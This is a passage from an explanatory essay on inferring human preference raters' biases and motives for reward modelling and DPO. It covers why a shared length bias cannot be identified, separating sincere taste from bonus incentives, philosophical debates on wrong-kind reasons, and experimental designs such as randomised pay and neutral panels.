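2. Subtract c from every rater's coefficient. The rater's term becomes θ_k(δ_A − δ_B) − c(δ_A − δ_B).
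3. Add the two parts. The terms in c cancel, which leaves r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B), as before.

The probability of every choice stays the same, so no set of choices can provide evidence for one value of c over another. The table shows an example with c = 0.7.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the long response | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Score of the short response | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dev's length coefficient | 1.2 | 0.5 |
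| Eva's length coefficient | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Chance that Dev picks the long response | 67% | 67% |
| Chance that Eva picks the long response | 43% | 43% |

In the "before" column, the long response is worse and both raters are biased towards length. In the "after" column, the long response is better and Eva is biased against length. The ratings fit both accounts equally well, but training on one account would produce a very different model from training on the other. In DPO, moving c into the score multiplies by e^(c/β) the odds that the trained model gives a response with the feature rather than an otherwise identical one without it. Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With c = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,100.

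Hiring more raters doesn't help, because the same c is subtracted from every new coefficient. Asking people to check one another's labels has a similar weakness. *JABER* (2026) presents a method for checking preference labels one step at a time. It starts from the observation that two checkers may approve a label because it is correct or because they share a bias, such as a liking for long answers.

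Suppose a label that favours the longer answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a checker who judges on merit is right 80% of the time. Two independent approvals raise the chance to 97%. But if there is a 50% chance that all the checkers share a bias and approve any label that favours the longer answer, two approvals raise it only to 79%. A third lowers it to 78%, because unanimous approval is also evidence of the bias. JABER keeps both explanations open and looks for a more informative check, but this requires a model of how biased checkers behave.

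The value of c therefore has to come from something other than the choices. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of such an anchor a normative decision.

An analyst can also make that decision without noticing. If the reward model can't represent length, it can't absorb c, and the fit returns a single value for the average coefficient. That value depends on the untested assumption that length has no merit.

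### What common comparisons fix

The differences between raters can be inferred more reliably. Ferrara and colleagues first show that all the best-fitting solutions give the same probability for any given choice. If two solutions gave a choice different probabilities, averaging the solutions would produce a better fit than either, so neither could have been the best.

For any two best-fitting solutions, Δr is the change in a response's score from the first to the second, and Δθ_k is the change in rater k's coefficient.

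1. Take a pair in which A has the feature and B does not. Its log-odds must stay the same for each rater who judged it, so Δr(A) − Δr(B) + Δθ_k = 0.
2. The score changes don't depend on who judged the pair. If Ana and Ben both judged it, their coefficients must therefore change by the same amount.
3. If Ben and Caro both judged some other mixed pair, their coefficients must also change by the same amount, so all three raters move together.
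4. If a chain of this kind connects every rater, all the coefficients move by one common amount, and the difference between any two raters stays fixed.

Assigning pairs to raters at random usually creates the chain, as in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. But a company breaks the chain if it gives one contracting firm its coding prompts and another its medical prompts. Each firm's coefficients then include a separate unknown constant, so an analyst could rank the raters within a firm but could not tell which firm favours length more.

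PRISM is an extreme case because participants wrote their own prompts, so most of them have no prompts in common with anyone else. To compare their coefficients, an analyst would have to assume that a reward model's scores mean the same thing on one person's prompts as on another's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related, more general point that preference data determine only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of comparison they cover.

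### Taste, motive and stake

Knowing that one rater leans further than another does not explain why. To look for the cause, we can split the rater's coefficient in two:

log-odds of choosing A = merit difference + taste × feature + motive × stake

The feature is 1 if A is the longer answer, −1 if B is, and 0 if they are equally long. The stake is 1 if choosing A earns the bonus, −1 if choosing B does, and 0 if there is no bonus. Taste covers any sincere view of the feature, including Ana's belief that long answers explain more.

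If the bonus always goes with the longer answer, the feature and the stake are the same number in every pair. The equation becomes

log-odds of choosing A = merit difference + (taste + motive) × feature

and the choices determine only the sum. The table applies this to Ana and Ben, treating their pairs as otherwise evenly matched, and adds a rater whose lean is partly sincere.

| Rater | Taste | Motive | Sum | Picks long with the bonus | Picks long without it |
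|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | −0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 80% | 40% |
| Partly sincere rater | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 80% | 60% |

The last column shows why the split matters in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from behaviour and distinguishes models that summarise what people do from models that recover the preferences behind it. A model that only summarised these three raters' choices would predict them well until the company dropped the bonus.

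Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been very high for a long time and has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Economists made up for the missing variation by assuming that car owners choose rationally. They then worked out which preferences would explain the owners' behaviour and used those to estimate the effect of a cut.

Software often prints separate estimates of taste and motive even when the data contain no variation, because many programs penalise large coefficients. If the penalty treats taste and motive alike, a fit with plenty of data splits their sum evenly, at about 0.7 each, for all three raters. If the analyst expects tastes to have nine times the variance of motives, the split becomes about 1.25 and 0.14. The penalty produces both splits, and neither is right for Ana or Ben.

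### When stake and feature nearly coincide

If the bonus sometimes goes with the shorter answer, the data can separate taste from motive, but perhaps very slowly. The variance of each estimate grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between feature and stake. The table gives the standard errors for a rater who has judged 1,000 pairs of unequal length. It assumes that the analyst knows the merit of every response and that each choice is close to even, so real errors would be larger.

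| Correlation | Pairs where the bonus goes with the shorter answer | Variance inflation | Standard error of taste or motive | Standard error of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 10.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50.3 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | no estimate | 0.06 |

A motive of 0.8 would raise the probability of an otherwise even choice from 50% to 69%. An analyst could clearly detect that motive at a correlation of 0.95 but not at 0.99, even though they would know the sum of taste and motive precisely in both cases. Few raters judge 1,000 such pairs. The average MultiPref rater judged roughly 80, which would give a standard error of about 0.72 at a correlation of 0.95.

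The estimates are also fragile, because all the information for separating motive from taste comes from the few pairs in which the bonus goes with the shorter answer. If the analyst overrates the long answers in those pairs by 0.8, the estimate of the motive will be 0.4 too high and the estimate of taste 0.4 too low, however many other pairs the rater has judged.

In 20 of Ana and Ben's 100 pairs, the long answer is obviously padded, and Ben expects the reviewer to choose the short one. If the analyst uses length as the feature and the reviewer's expected choice as the stake, their correlation is only 0.6, which seems to provide some useful variation. But both raters followed the expected choice in all 100 pairs, so the fit would attribute all their choices to the bonus.

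That conclusion is right for Ben but wrong for Ana, who rejected the padded answers because she thought they were worse. She likes longer answers when the extra length explains something, but the analyst's length feature couldn't represent that preference. Adding padding as a second feature would correct the model of Ana, but length and padding together would then predict the stake perfectly, so the choices could no longer show how much was due to taste and how much to the stake. An honest rater with subtle tastes can therefore look more motivated by the stake than one with simple tastes.

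*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in economics. It studies people for whom attention is costly, so a poor choice may reflect either weak preferences or the cost of looking closely. In its benchmark case, which leaves out unobserved differences between people, separate variables shift the utilities and the cost of attention. This variation is enough to identify the cost and one part of utility under very weak assumptions, even if people's beliefs are wrong and the researcher doesn't know them. Another part of utility is harder to recover without knowing those beliefs. For ratings, the equivalent would be a pay rule that changes while the responses stay the same.

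### Goals and decision processes

The equation assumes that merit, taste and motive add together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what can be inferred from behaviour without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, errors and biases. An observer sees only the *policy*, the rule that gives the person's action in every situation.

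Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, which defines a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. More observation cannot help identify the reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

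Ben's choices, for example, fit someone who wants the bonus and pursues it sensibly. They also fit someone who wants to pick the better answer but overrates length, someone who wants to pick the worse answer but always gets it backwards, and someone who has no goal and follows a fixed rule.

Some of these accounts seem absurd, and a natural response is to choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. They describe three accounts that fit any policy but reveal nothing about the person:

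- The planner always follows the policy, and every action has a reward of zero.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

The three empty accounts are each at most slightly longer than the shortest account of any kind. Any program that produces a correct planner and reward function can be extended to produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward function, and then to turn the policy into any of the three. This takes only a few more lines, provided that the programming language can express these operations briefly.

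The same approach shows that simplicity can't reliably determine whether a person has a particular goal or its opposite. If the reward function is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever it receives, behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. Describing a rater who wants bad answers but always picks good ones is therefore about as simple as describing one who wants good answers and picks them.

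Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include such details and judgements about what counts as irrational, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

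This is the weakest part of their case, and they present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. Human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible account of it could be very long and still be the shortest one that generates it. The argument may also apply too widely, since similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe. But the result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. A better measure of simplicity also wouldn't do much to tell Ana and Ben apart, because liking long answers and wanting a bonus for long answers are both simple explanations.

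### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

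In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough alone, since a planner with reversed goals can be just as consistent. So in one version they also assumed that the person is close to optimal, and in another that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. With either addition, the impossibility result no longer obviously applies.

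The tests used simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning an agent's planner from data could give better estimates of its goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was a neural network, and using it instead of an exact planner reduced accuracy by far more than learning the planner improved it.

Assumptions about errors can also help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. An observer who knows only that the agent's average shortfall shrinks towards zero can, in general, infer just which action the agent prefers in each situation. If the agent instead makes large mistakes less often than small ones, according to an exact formula of the kind behind the Bradley-Terry model, the observer can also infer from its mistakes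 how much it prefers one action to another. The paper bounds the error in preferences inferred this way, with the caveat that real people don't follow the formula exactly.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and in the paper's experiments better human models consistently gave better reward estimates. An analyst who improves a model of raters can therefore usually expect some benefit, but it is not guaranteed.

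Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out a rater who wants bad answers and always fails to pick them, but it doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben, because both pursue their goals competently and both goals lead to the same clicks. Knowing a rater's goals in some tasks is more promising. If the analyst knew how Ben chose when no bonus was available, the difference between those choices and his paid ones would show the effect of the bonus.

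### The demon and its threat

Philosophers have tried to separate right-kind from wrong-kind reasons by their source. Derek Parfit distinguished *object-given* reasons, which come from facts about the thing a person has an attitude towards, from *state-given* reasons, which come from facts about having the attitude. When the demon demands that you desire mud, the desire protects you, so your reason is state-given and doesn't show that mud is worth desiring. Similarly, an answer's accuracy would give a rater an object-given reason to prefer it, and a bonus for preferring it would give a state-given one.

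Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, reply that the distinction is too easy to evade. If desiring the mud would spare you pain, then the mud also has the property that desiring it would spare you pain. Every property of the attitude corresponds to a property of the object in this way, so anyone can redescribe a state-given reason as an object-given one.

A defender could answer that the mud's new property isn't genuine because it only restates a fact about the desire. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find this answer attractive, but point out that it fails when the demon demands admiration for itself, because the demon's readiness to punish people is a genuine feature of it.

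The redescription moves a benefit from the attitude to the object, much as the proof about shared bias moves a constant from the raters' coefficients to the response's score. A response that recommends a sponsor's product is like the demon that demands admiration, since the recommendation really is part of the response.

But the philosophical argument is about how to classify a single fact, the threat, which everyone in the story knows about. Ana believes long answers are better, and Ben wants the bonus. These are different facts that lead to the same choices, and no definition would help an analyst tell which one is present. A message in which Ben complained about long answers would help the analyst, but it wouldn't help settle the philosophical argument.

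The philosophers' redescription is also broader than the proof. It can turn a reason that only Ben has into a property of the answer, namely that choosing it would earn Ben money. But a reward model's scores can account only for a bias that all raters share.

The approach in Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) suits ratings better. She defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. If believing that the butler is guilty would save your life, that bears on whether the belief is good to have, but not on whether he did it. On this account, Ana and Ben were answering different questions, but their clicks don't show which question each answered.

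Persson (2007), in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, argues that the threat is really a reason to want to desire the mud, because nobody can reason directly from the threat to the desire. Like Raz's observation about admiration, this argument doesn't apply to clicks.

Gerald Lang's proposal is the closest to an experiment. He counts a reason for an attitude as the right kind if it would remain even if the attitude brought us no benefit. Jonas Olson objected that a demon might threaten to harm other people unless we admire it. Admiring it would then bring us no benefit, but the reason would still be of the wrong kind. Rowland (2013), in *Wrong Kind of Reasons and Consequences*, therefore revises the test to set aside all the additional consequences of having the attitude, whoever they affect.

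Olson's objection applies directly to raters. Cancelling the bonus removes Ben's stake, but a rater who promotes a cause has a stake that no change in pay would affect. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen raise the further difficulty that an attitude may be valuable in itself, apart from its effects. A rater might likewise favour one side out of loyalty and keep doing so after every reward had gone. Philosophers can stipulate which reasons would remain without the threat, but an analyst has to change the stake and see what the rater does.

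## Varying the stake and adding neutral raters

As long as the bonus always goes with the longer answer, Ben's motive and Ana's taste produce the same choices. If the company changes the bonus but keeps the answers the same, only Ben has a reason to choose differently. Comparing choices before and after the change isolates the effect of the bonus, because merit and taste stay the same.

### Paying a bonus on some pairs only

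The simplest design randomises pay within each rater's work. For every pair of answers, a computer randomly chooses whether the rater earns a bonus for matching a reviewer who likes long answers or a flat fee whatever they choose. The rater has to see the pay rule before choosing, or it can't influence the choice. If the company instead paid bonuses only on difficult prompts, and long answers suit difficult prompts, long answers would win more often under the bonus even if every rater were honest.

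Suppose ten raters each judge 40 pairs with the bonus and 40 without, which gives 400 pairs in each arm of the experiment. The long answer wins 72% of the time with the bonus and 60% without it. The difference is 12 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 400 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 400) = 0.033

or 3.3 points. The difference is 3.6 standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. The table compares this with what the same design can show about one rater. Ben's row uses his earlier rates of 80% with the bonus and 40% without it.

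| Who is tested | Pairs in each arm | Difference | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters together | 400 | 12 points | 3.3 | 5 to 19 |
| One rater with the average shift | 40 | 12 points | 10.5 | −9 to 33 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 points | 10.0 | 20 to 60 |

An analyst can therefore show a motive in the group long before they can show one in a typical member. They would need about 240 pairs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point shift in one rater. Ben is an exception because the bonus reverses his usual choice.

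The group average also doesn't show how the motive is spread across raters. All ten might shift by 12 points, or three might shift by 40 and the other seven not at all. In the second case, the standard error of 3.3 points applies only to these ten people. Another ten from the same workforce might include one such rater or five, and allowing for that doubles the standard error to nearly 7 points. Spreading the same 800 pairs over 100 raters brings it back below 4. A company should therefore test many raters briefly to learn whether its pay scheme distorts ratings, but it has to test a particular rater at length to learn about that person.

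A bonus can also change choices by making people read more carefully. If careful reading reveals that long answers are often better, raters will choose the long answer more often under the bonus even if they aren't trying to match the reviewer. To separate the two effects, a third arm pays the bonus for matching a different reviewer, who likes short answers. Suppose the long answer wins 72% of the time under the first reviewer, 54% under the second and 60% under flat pay. The average of the two bonus arms is 63%, so extra care accounts for about 3 points. Half the gap between the two bonus arms, 9 points, is the effect of trying to match the reviewer.

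*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions from an AI system. The researchers randomised performance pay, and also varied the quality of the first three suggestions and the burden of the task, which they raised by requiring corrections. For raters who want to save effort, varying the burden is equivalent to varying the stake, because it changes how much effort a careful answer takes while the material stays the same.

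### Learning what pays before or after judging

The comparison of pay rules treats a rater's taste as fixed. Experiments on paid advice suggest that a stake can change what people believe, and that the effect depends on when they learn about the stake.

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), online participants recommended one of two gambles to a client who knew nothing about either. Gamble A had a 60% chance of paying $2. For gamble B, that chance was equally likely to be 80% or 40%. Each adviser saw one random draw from B. After a winning draw, B was worth $1.33 on average, compared with $1.20 for A, so B was the better recommendation. After a losing draw, B was worth $1.00, so A was better. Advisers earned a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular gamble, which was often the worse one for the client.

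The researchers randomly assigned some advisers to learn about the commission before the draw and others to see the draw first. All advisers knew both facts before making a recommendation.

| | Commission first | Draw first |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on the worse gamble | 79% recommended it | 62% recommended it |
| Commission on the better gamble | 89% recommended it | 86% recommended it |

When the commission conflicted with the client's interest, seeing the draw first reduced self-serving advice by 17 percentage points, but 62% of advisers still recommended the gamble that paid them. Error explains only a small part of that 62%, because the bottom row shows that just 11–14% chose the worse gamble when they had no incentive to. Showing both facts on one screen had a similar effect to showing the commission first. A rating company that prints the bonus rule above each pair should therefore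 not expect raters to be less self-serving because they can read the answers at the same time.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also asked advisers how likely it was that B was the poor version, and paid them for accuracy. When the draw had gone against their commission, advisers' beliefs stayed closer to even odds, as if they had given it less attention. 41% of advisers chose to learn their commission first even when this cost a third of its value, while 30% paid the same price to see the draw first. Among advisers with a conflict who got the order they wanted, those who had asked for the commission first recommended the gamble that paid the commission 19 to 20 percentage points more often. There was no gap among those who did not get their preferred order. A company can therefore reduce the bias by setting the order itself, even for raters who would rather learn what pays first.

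The effect of a bonus can also outlast the bonus. Chen and Gesche (2016), *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, paid some advisers to recommend a lottery so risky that few people should want it. According to a summary in Chen (2017), *Removing commissions does not restore impartial advice*, more than half of them recommended it, compared with almost nobody in a group without the bonus. The advisers then chose a lottery for themselves, with no bonus. Slightly under 10% of the unpaid group chose the risky one, and advisers who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to choose it. When they advised a second client, again with no bonus, 30% of the previously paid advisers still recommended the risky lottery. The researchers' explanation is that changing their advice would have shown the advisers that they could be bought, so they came to see the risky lottery as a good choice.

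If raters behave the same way, Ben's own preferences may change. After months of choosing long answers for money, he may pay less attention to padding and come to believe that long answers are better. He would then choose them without a bonus, honestly tell an interviewer that he prefers them, and look exactly like Ana. The bonus would still have caused his ratings, but only a comparison with similar raters who never worked under it could show this. These experiments lasted minutes and involved gambles with a calculable best choice, so they can't show how large the effect would be for raters who judge prose for months. I would expect at least some effect, because prose leaves more room for interpretation than a draw from an urn.

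### Hotel reviews on two websites

When researchers can't randomise the stake, they can sometimes compare two places that differ in how easily people can act on it. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used such a difference to look for fake hotel reviews. Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site, which made faking a review there much more expensive.

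A direct comparison of the two sites would prove little because their users differ. TripAdvisor reviewers gave an average of 3.52 stars and Expedia reviewers 3.95. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating. They argued that an owner with a single hotel has the strongest incentive, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but an owner caught posting it may be penalized at every hotel they own.

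Among 2,931 US hotels, the share of reviews with five stars on TripAdvisor minus the share on Expedia was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels. This difference was 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owners had several properties than for other hotels. Adding the two effects gives 5.5% of the average hotel's 120 TripAdvisor reviews, or about seven extra positive reviews for an independent hotel with a small owner. The same method suggests that a hotel next to such a competitor received about six more one- and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel.

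TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, and Mayzlin and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out as an explanation for the five-star reviews. The bad reviews are harder to explain by taste, because TripAdvisor's users would have to be more likely than Expedia's to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, which guests can rarely see. The other results also fit cheating, since a hotel's own type of ownership did not predict its bad reviews and its neighbours did not predict its good ones.

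An analyst could compare two rating firms in the same way. Suppose long answers win 72% of the time at a firm that pays a bonus for matching a reviewer and 60% at one that pays a flat rate. On coding prompts, where automatic tests rather than a reviewer decide the first firm's bonus, the figures are 58% and 55%. The 3-point gap on coding suggests that the firms' raters differ somewhat in taste, and the bonus would then account for the other 9 points of the 12-point gap. This assumes that the raters' tastes differ by the same amount on both kinds of prompt.

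Mayzlin and colleagues never try to decide whether a particular review is fake. They also can't estimate the amount of cheating common to all hotels, because it cancels out of their comparison.

### Anchors for the shared lean

A randomised bonus has the same limitation. It shows how much the bonus adds to raters' preference for long answers, but not whether the preference that remains under flat pay is a bias or a fair judgement of merit. To tell which it is, the analyst needs evidence from outside the ratings.

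The analyst can add a small panel of neutral raters and set their length coefficient to zero. The panel has to judge some of the same pairs as the other raters. In the earlier example, Dev's coefficient could be either 1.2 or 0.5, and Eva's is 1.0 below Dev's. If Dev leans towards length by 0.5 more than the panel does, then Dev's bias is 0.5, Eva's is −0.5, and the long response is the better one. If Dev leans by 1.2 more, then Dev's bias is 1.2 and the long response is worse.

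The panel's errors affect everyone's estimates. With 200 mixed pairs, the standard error of the panel's coefficient is at least √(4/200) = 0.14, and more ratings from people outside the panel don't reduce it. DPO magnifies such errors. When β is 0.1, an error of 0.14 changes the trained model's odds in favour of the feature by a factor of about four. With 2,000 pairs, the factor falls to about 1.6. A panel large enough to measure bias may therefore be too small to train on.

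A company can instead choose a target rate for the finished model. Ferrara and colleagues set the target at one half for names that suggest a gender or race, then search for the constant that makes the model's outputs meet it. This works when the company knows what the outputs should look like. Length has no obvious target, since nobody knows what share of answers ought to be long. Meeting a target also doesn't show whether the raters were fair or badly biased, because the company would reach the same target either way.

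The third kind of anchor is a set of yes-or-no judgements of single responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use them in a model where each response has an average score r and a spread s, which is large when people disagree about it. The probability of preferring A to B is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding the same number to every score leaves this probability unchanged, and so does multiplying all scores and spreads by the same positive number. Pairs alone therefore can't determine the level or the scale.

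Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough to fix both. Suppose people say whether each response is acceptable, meaning that it scores above τ₁, and whether it is good, meaning that it scores above a higher τ₂. The share who say yes to each question is Φ((r − τ) / s). If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two shares, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

The thresholds here are fixed at 0 and 1. If 84% of people call response A acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so A has a score of 1 and a spread of 1. If the shares for response B are 69% and 31%, it has a score of 0.5 and the same spread. The model then predicts that 64% of people prefer A. If every score and spread were doubled, the model would still predict 64%, but it would also predict that 69% of people call A good, when only 50% do.

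This result doesn't separate merit from a shared liking for length. The model assumes that people use the same underlying score to compare two responses as they do to judge whether one is good. If everyone adds 0.5 to long answers when comparing them, they will also call long answers good too often, and the recovered scores for those answers will be 0.5 too high. The thresholds help only if the yes-or-no judgments come from people without that bias. In the paper's experiments, these judgments came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, which could also be biased about length. The method improved reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref, but that is evidence about modelling disagreement rather than removing a shared bias.

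Judgements of single answers are less useful for detecting motives, but they can help. A rater who gets a bonus for picking the reviewer's favourite of two answers earns nothing extra for calling one answer acceptable. Ben could therefore call a bloated answer poor without losing money, though he might not if he already believes what he has been paid to say.

### Who counts as neutral

A rater with no stake still has tastes and may still report inaccurately. Chung and Harbaugh (2018), in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, conclude that openness about experts' incentives can improve communication but doesn't necessarily make their advice unbiased. A rater who knows that the company hired them to be neutral might pick short answers in doubtful cases to avoid seeming to favour long ones.

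For some features, the company can test a panel's neutrality directly. Ferrara and colleagues' simulated data included pairs in which the same response appeared under two names. Real raters who are neutral about names should split such pairs evenly. No equivalent test exists for length, because adding words changes the response. Padding an answer with empty sentences comes close, but a panel could reject obvious padding and still overrate long answers with real content.

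The company can also recruit two panels from different backgrounds. If their length coefficients differ by 0.6, at most one panel is neutral. If they agree, the panels may both be neutral or share the same bias, and their choices can't show which. The company therefore has to justify a panel's neutrality by how it recruited and paid the members. They should have no stake in the answers and, given Chen and Gesche's results, no history of working under the bonus. If raters are supposed to apply the designers' preferences, the designers can serve as the panel.

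### An audit of raters' working conditions

The same logic applies to influences other than stakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, discussed earlier, have proposed an audit to look for the effects of stress, but nobody has run it yet. They predict that raters under sustained strain will increasingly prefer answers that delay practical advice and offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. The strain could come from disturbing preference pairs or from the raters' earlier safety work, such as labelling violent material.

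The most direct of their five predictions is that this preference grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' private records, because public datasets rarely show what a rater saw before, how long they had been working or whether they had taken a break. An analyst with timestamps and rater identities could estimate exposure from measures such as the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work, and check whether choices drift within a session. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after the analyst controlled for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions.

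The planned pilot study examines chatbots instead of raters. It would give each of 200 prompts five times to three versions of one open model, saved at successive stages of training. A quarter of the prompts concern trauma, a quarter concern loneliness, and the rest are neutral questions or borderline safety cases. Software would measure features such as how early an answer offers validation and how much of the answer redirects the user to other help.

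The pilot can show whether these measurements are reliable and whether they change between stages, but it can't link a change to human stress, because GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons used in the model's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say a causal claim would need data on individual raters or a controlled experiment, such as one comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. They add that such an experiment would need ethical review because it could retraumatise people. A less harmful version might randomise the order of tasks that raters would do anyway, so that some judge preference pairs before a block of disturbing material and others after it.

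Their paper also contains a warning for anyone who varies pay. Raters on the same team share managers and schedules and talk to each other, so their choices may be correlated. With teams of 200, one rating per person and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand ratings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work. At that correlation, if a company gave the bonus to two whole teams and flat pay to two others, the standard error of the 12-point difference would rise from 3.3 points to about 15.

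### What can defeat these designs

Carry-over makes a motive's effect look smaller. If half of the bonus's effect on Ben persists when he rates flat-pay pairs, he will choose the long answer on 60% of them instead of 40%, and the measured effect of the bonus will be 20 points instead of 40. Assigning each rater to one pay rule for the whole study avoids this, but differences in taste between raters then no longer cancel out. If raters' tastes have a standard deviation of 15 points, 20 raters with 40 pairs each give a standard error of about 7.4 points. Using 200 raters with four pairs each reduces it to 3.8.

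Unrecorded stakes cause a different error. Flat pay removes the bonus, but a rater may still fear suspension for disagreeing with the reviewer. If this fear is equally strong in both arms, the 12-point difference correctly measures the effect of the bonus, but the 60% under flat pay does not reflect the raters' honest taste. And if a team leader privately ranks raters by how often they match the reviewer on all pairs, the raters may already be trying as hard as they can to match, so that the bonus adds nothing. The analyst would then find no difference between the arms and might clear a group in which everyone was guessing the reviewer's choice. The comparison would also fail to detect a rater who wants to promote a cause.

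Raters may also notice the test, because it only works if they know their pay has changed. The company can still hide the test's purpose. Some raters may not believe that the flat-pay pairs are free of checks. If half the raters ignore the change, the 12-point effect shrinks to 6, and the analyst needs about four times as many pairs to detect it.

Other raters may see what the company is looking for and keep choosing long answers under flat pay to appear consistent, since they earn the same whichever answer they pick. The arm with the second reviewer pays a bonus for matching that reviewer. If the reviewer likes short answers, Ben gives up money on every pair where he pretends to prefer the long one.

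## Testing raters whose stake is known

A company can learn whether pay affects ratings by changing the pay, but it doesn't have to when raters rank their competitors, because each rater gains from a different result and the analyst knows which one. If a bonus always goes with the long answer, the analyst can't tell a rater who wants the bonus from one who prefers long answers. But if every rater wrote one of the competing answers, each has a stake in a different answer, so a taste that all raters share can't explain why each rater's ranking helps their own answer.

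### Marking down a rival

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) created such stakes in a laboratory for *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*. As The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* describes, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round they also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display. Each displayed picture earned a fixed sum in one condition, while the successful artists shared the reward in the competitive condition.

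Under competition, many reviewers deliberately gave low scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed with one another less. The researchers used 23,627 evaluations from people outside the experiment to judge the pictures' quality, and found that competition led reviewers to reject more good pictures without improving the average quality of those on display.

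Participants chose their own exhibitions, so competitors were not randomly assigned. But people who choose the same exhibition probably have similar tastes, which should raise the scores they give each other. Taste is therefore a poor explanation for the low scores.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *An Examination of Sources of Peer-Review Bias* analysed 7,383 sets of ratings of posters submitted to a professional society's conferences. Reviewers who had submitted a poster gave lower average ratings than reviewers who had not. They may have wanted to hold back their competitors, or they may have sincerely thought their own work better than average and judged other posters against it.

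Both studies used scores, which make the simplest manipulation easy to see. A reviewer who gives every rival the lowest score benefits however good their own work is, but this lowers the average score they give. A more careful reviewer can keep that average normal by marking strong rivals down and weak ones up. If the company asks for rankings instead, averages can't expose manipulation, because every reviewer uses each rank exactly once and so has the same average.

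### A test for rankings

*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test for this case. Suppose a company asks five writers to answer the same prompt and has each of them rank three of the other answers. An answer gets one point for a first place, two for a second and three for a third. The answer with the lowest total wins, tied answers share a place, and writers of higher-placed answers earn more.

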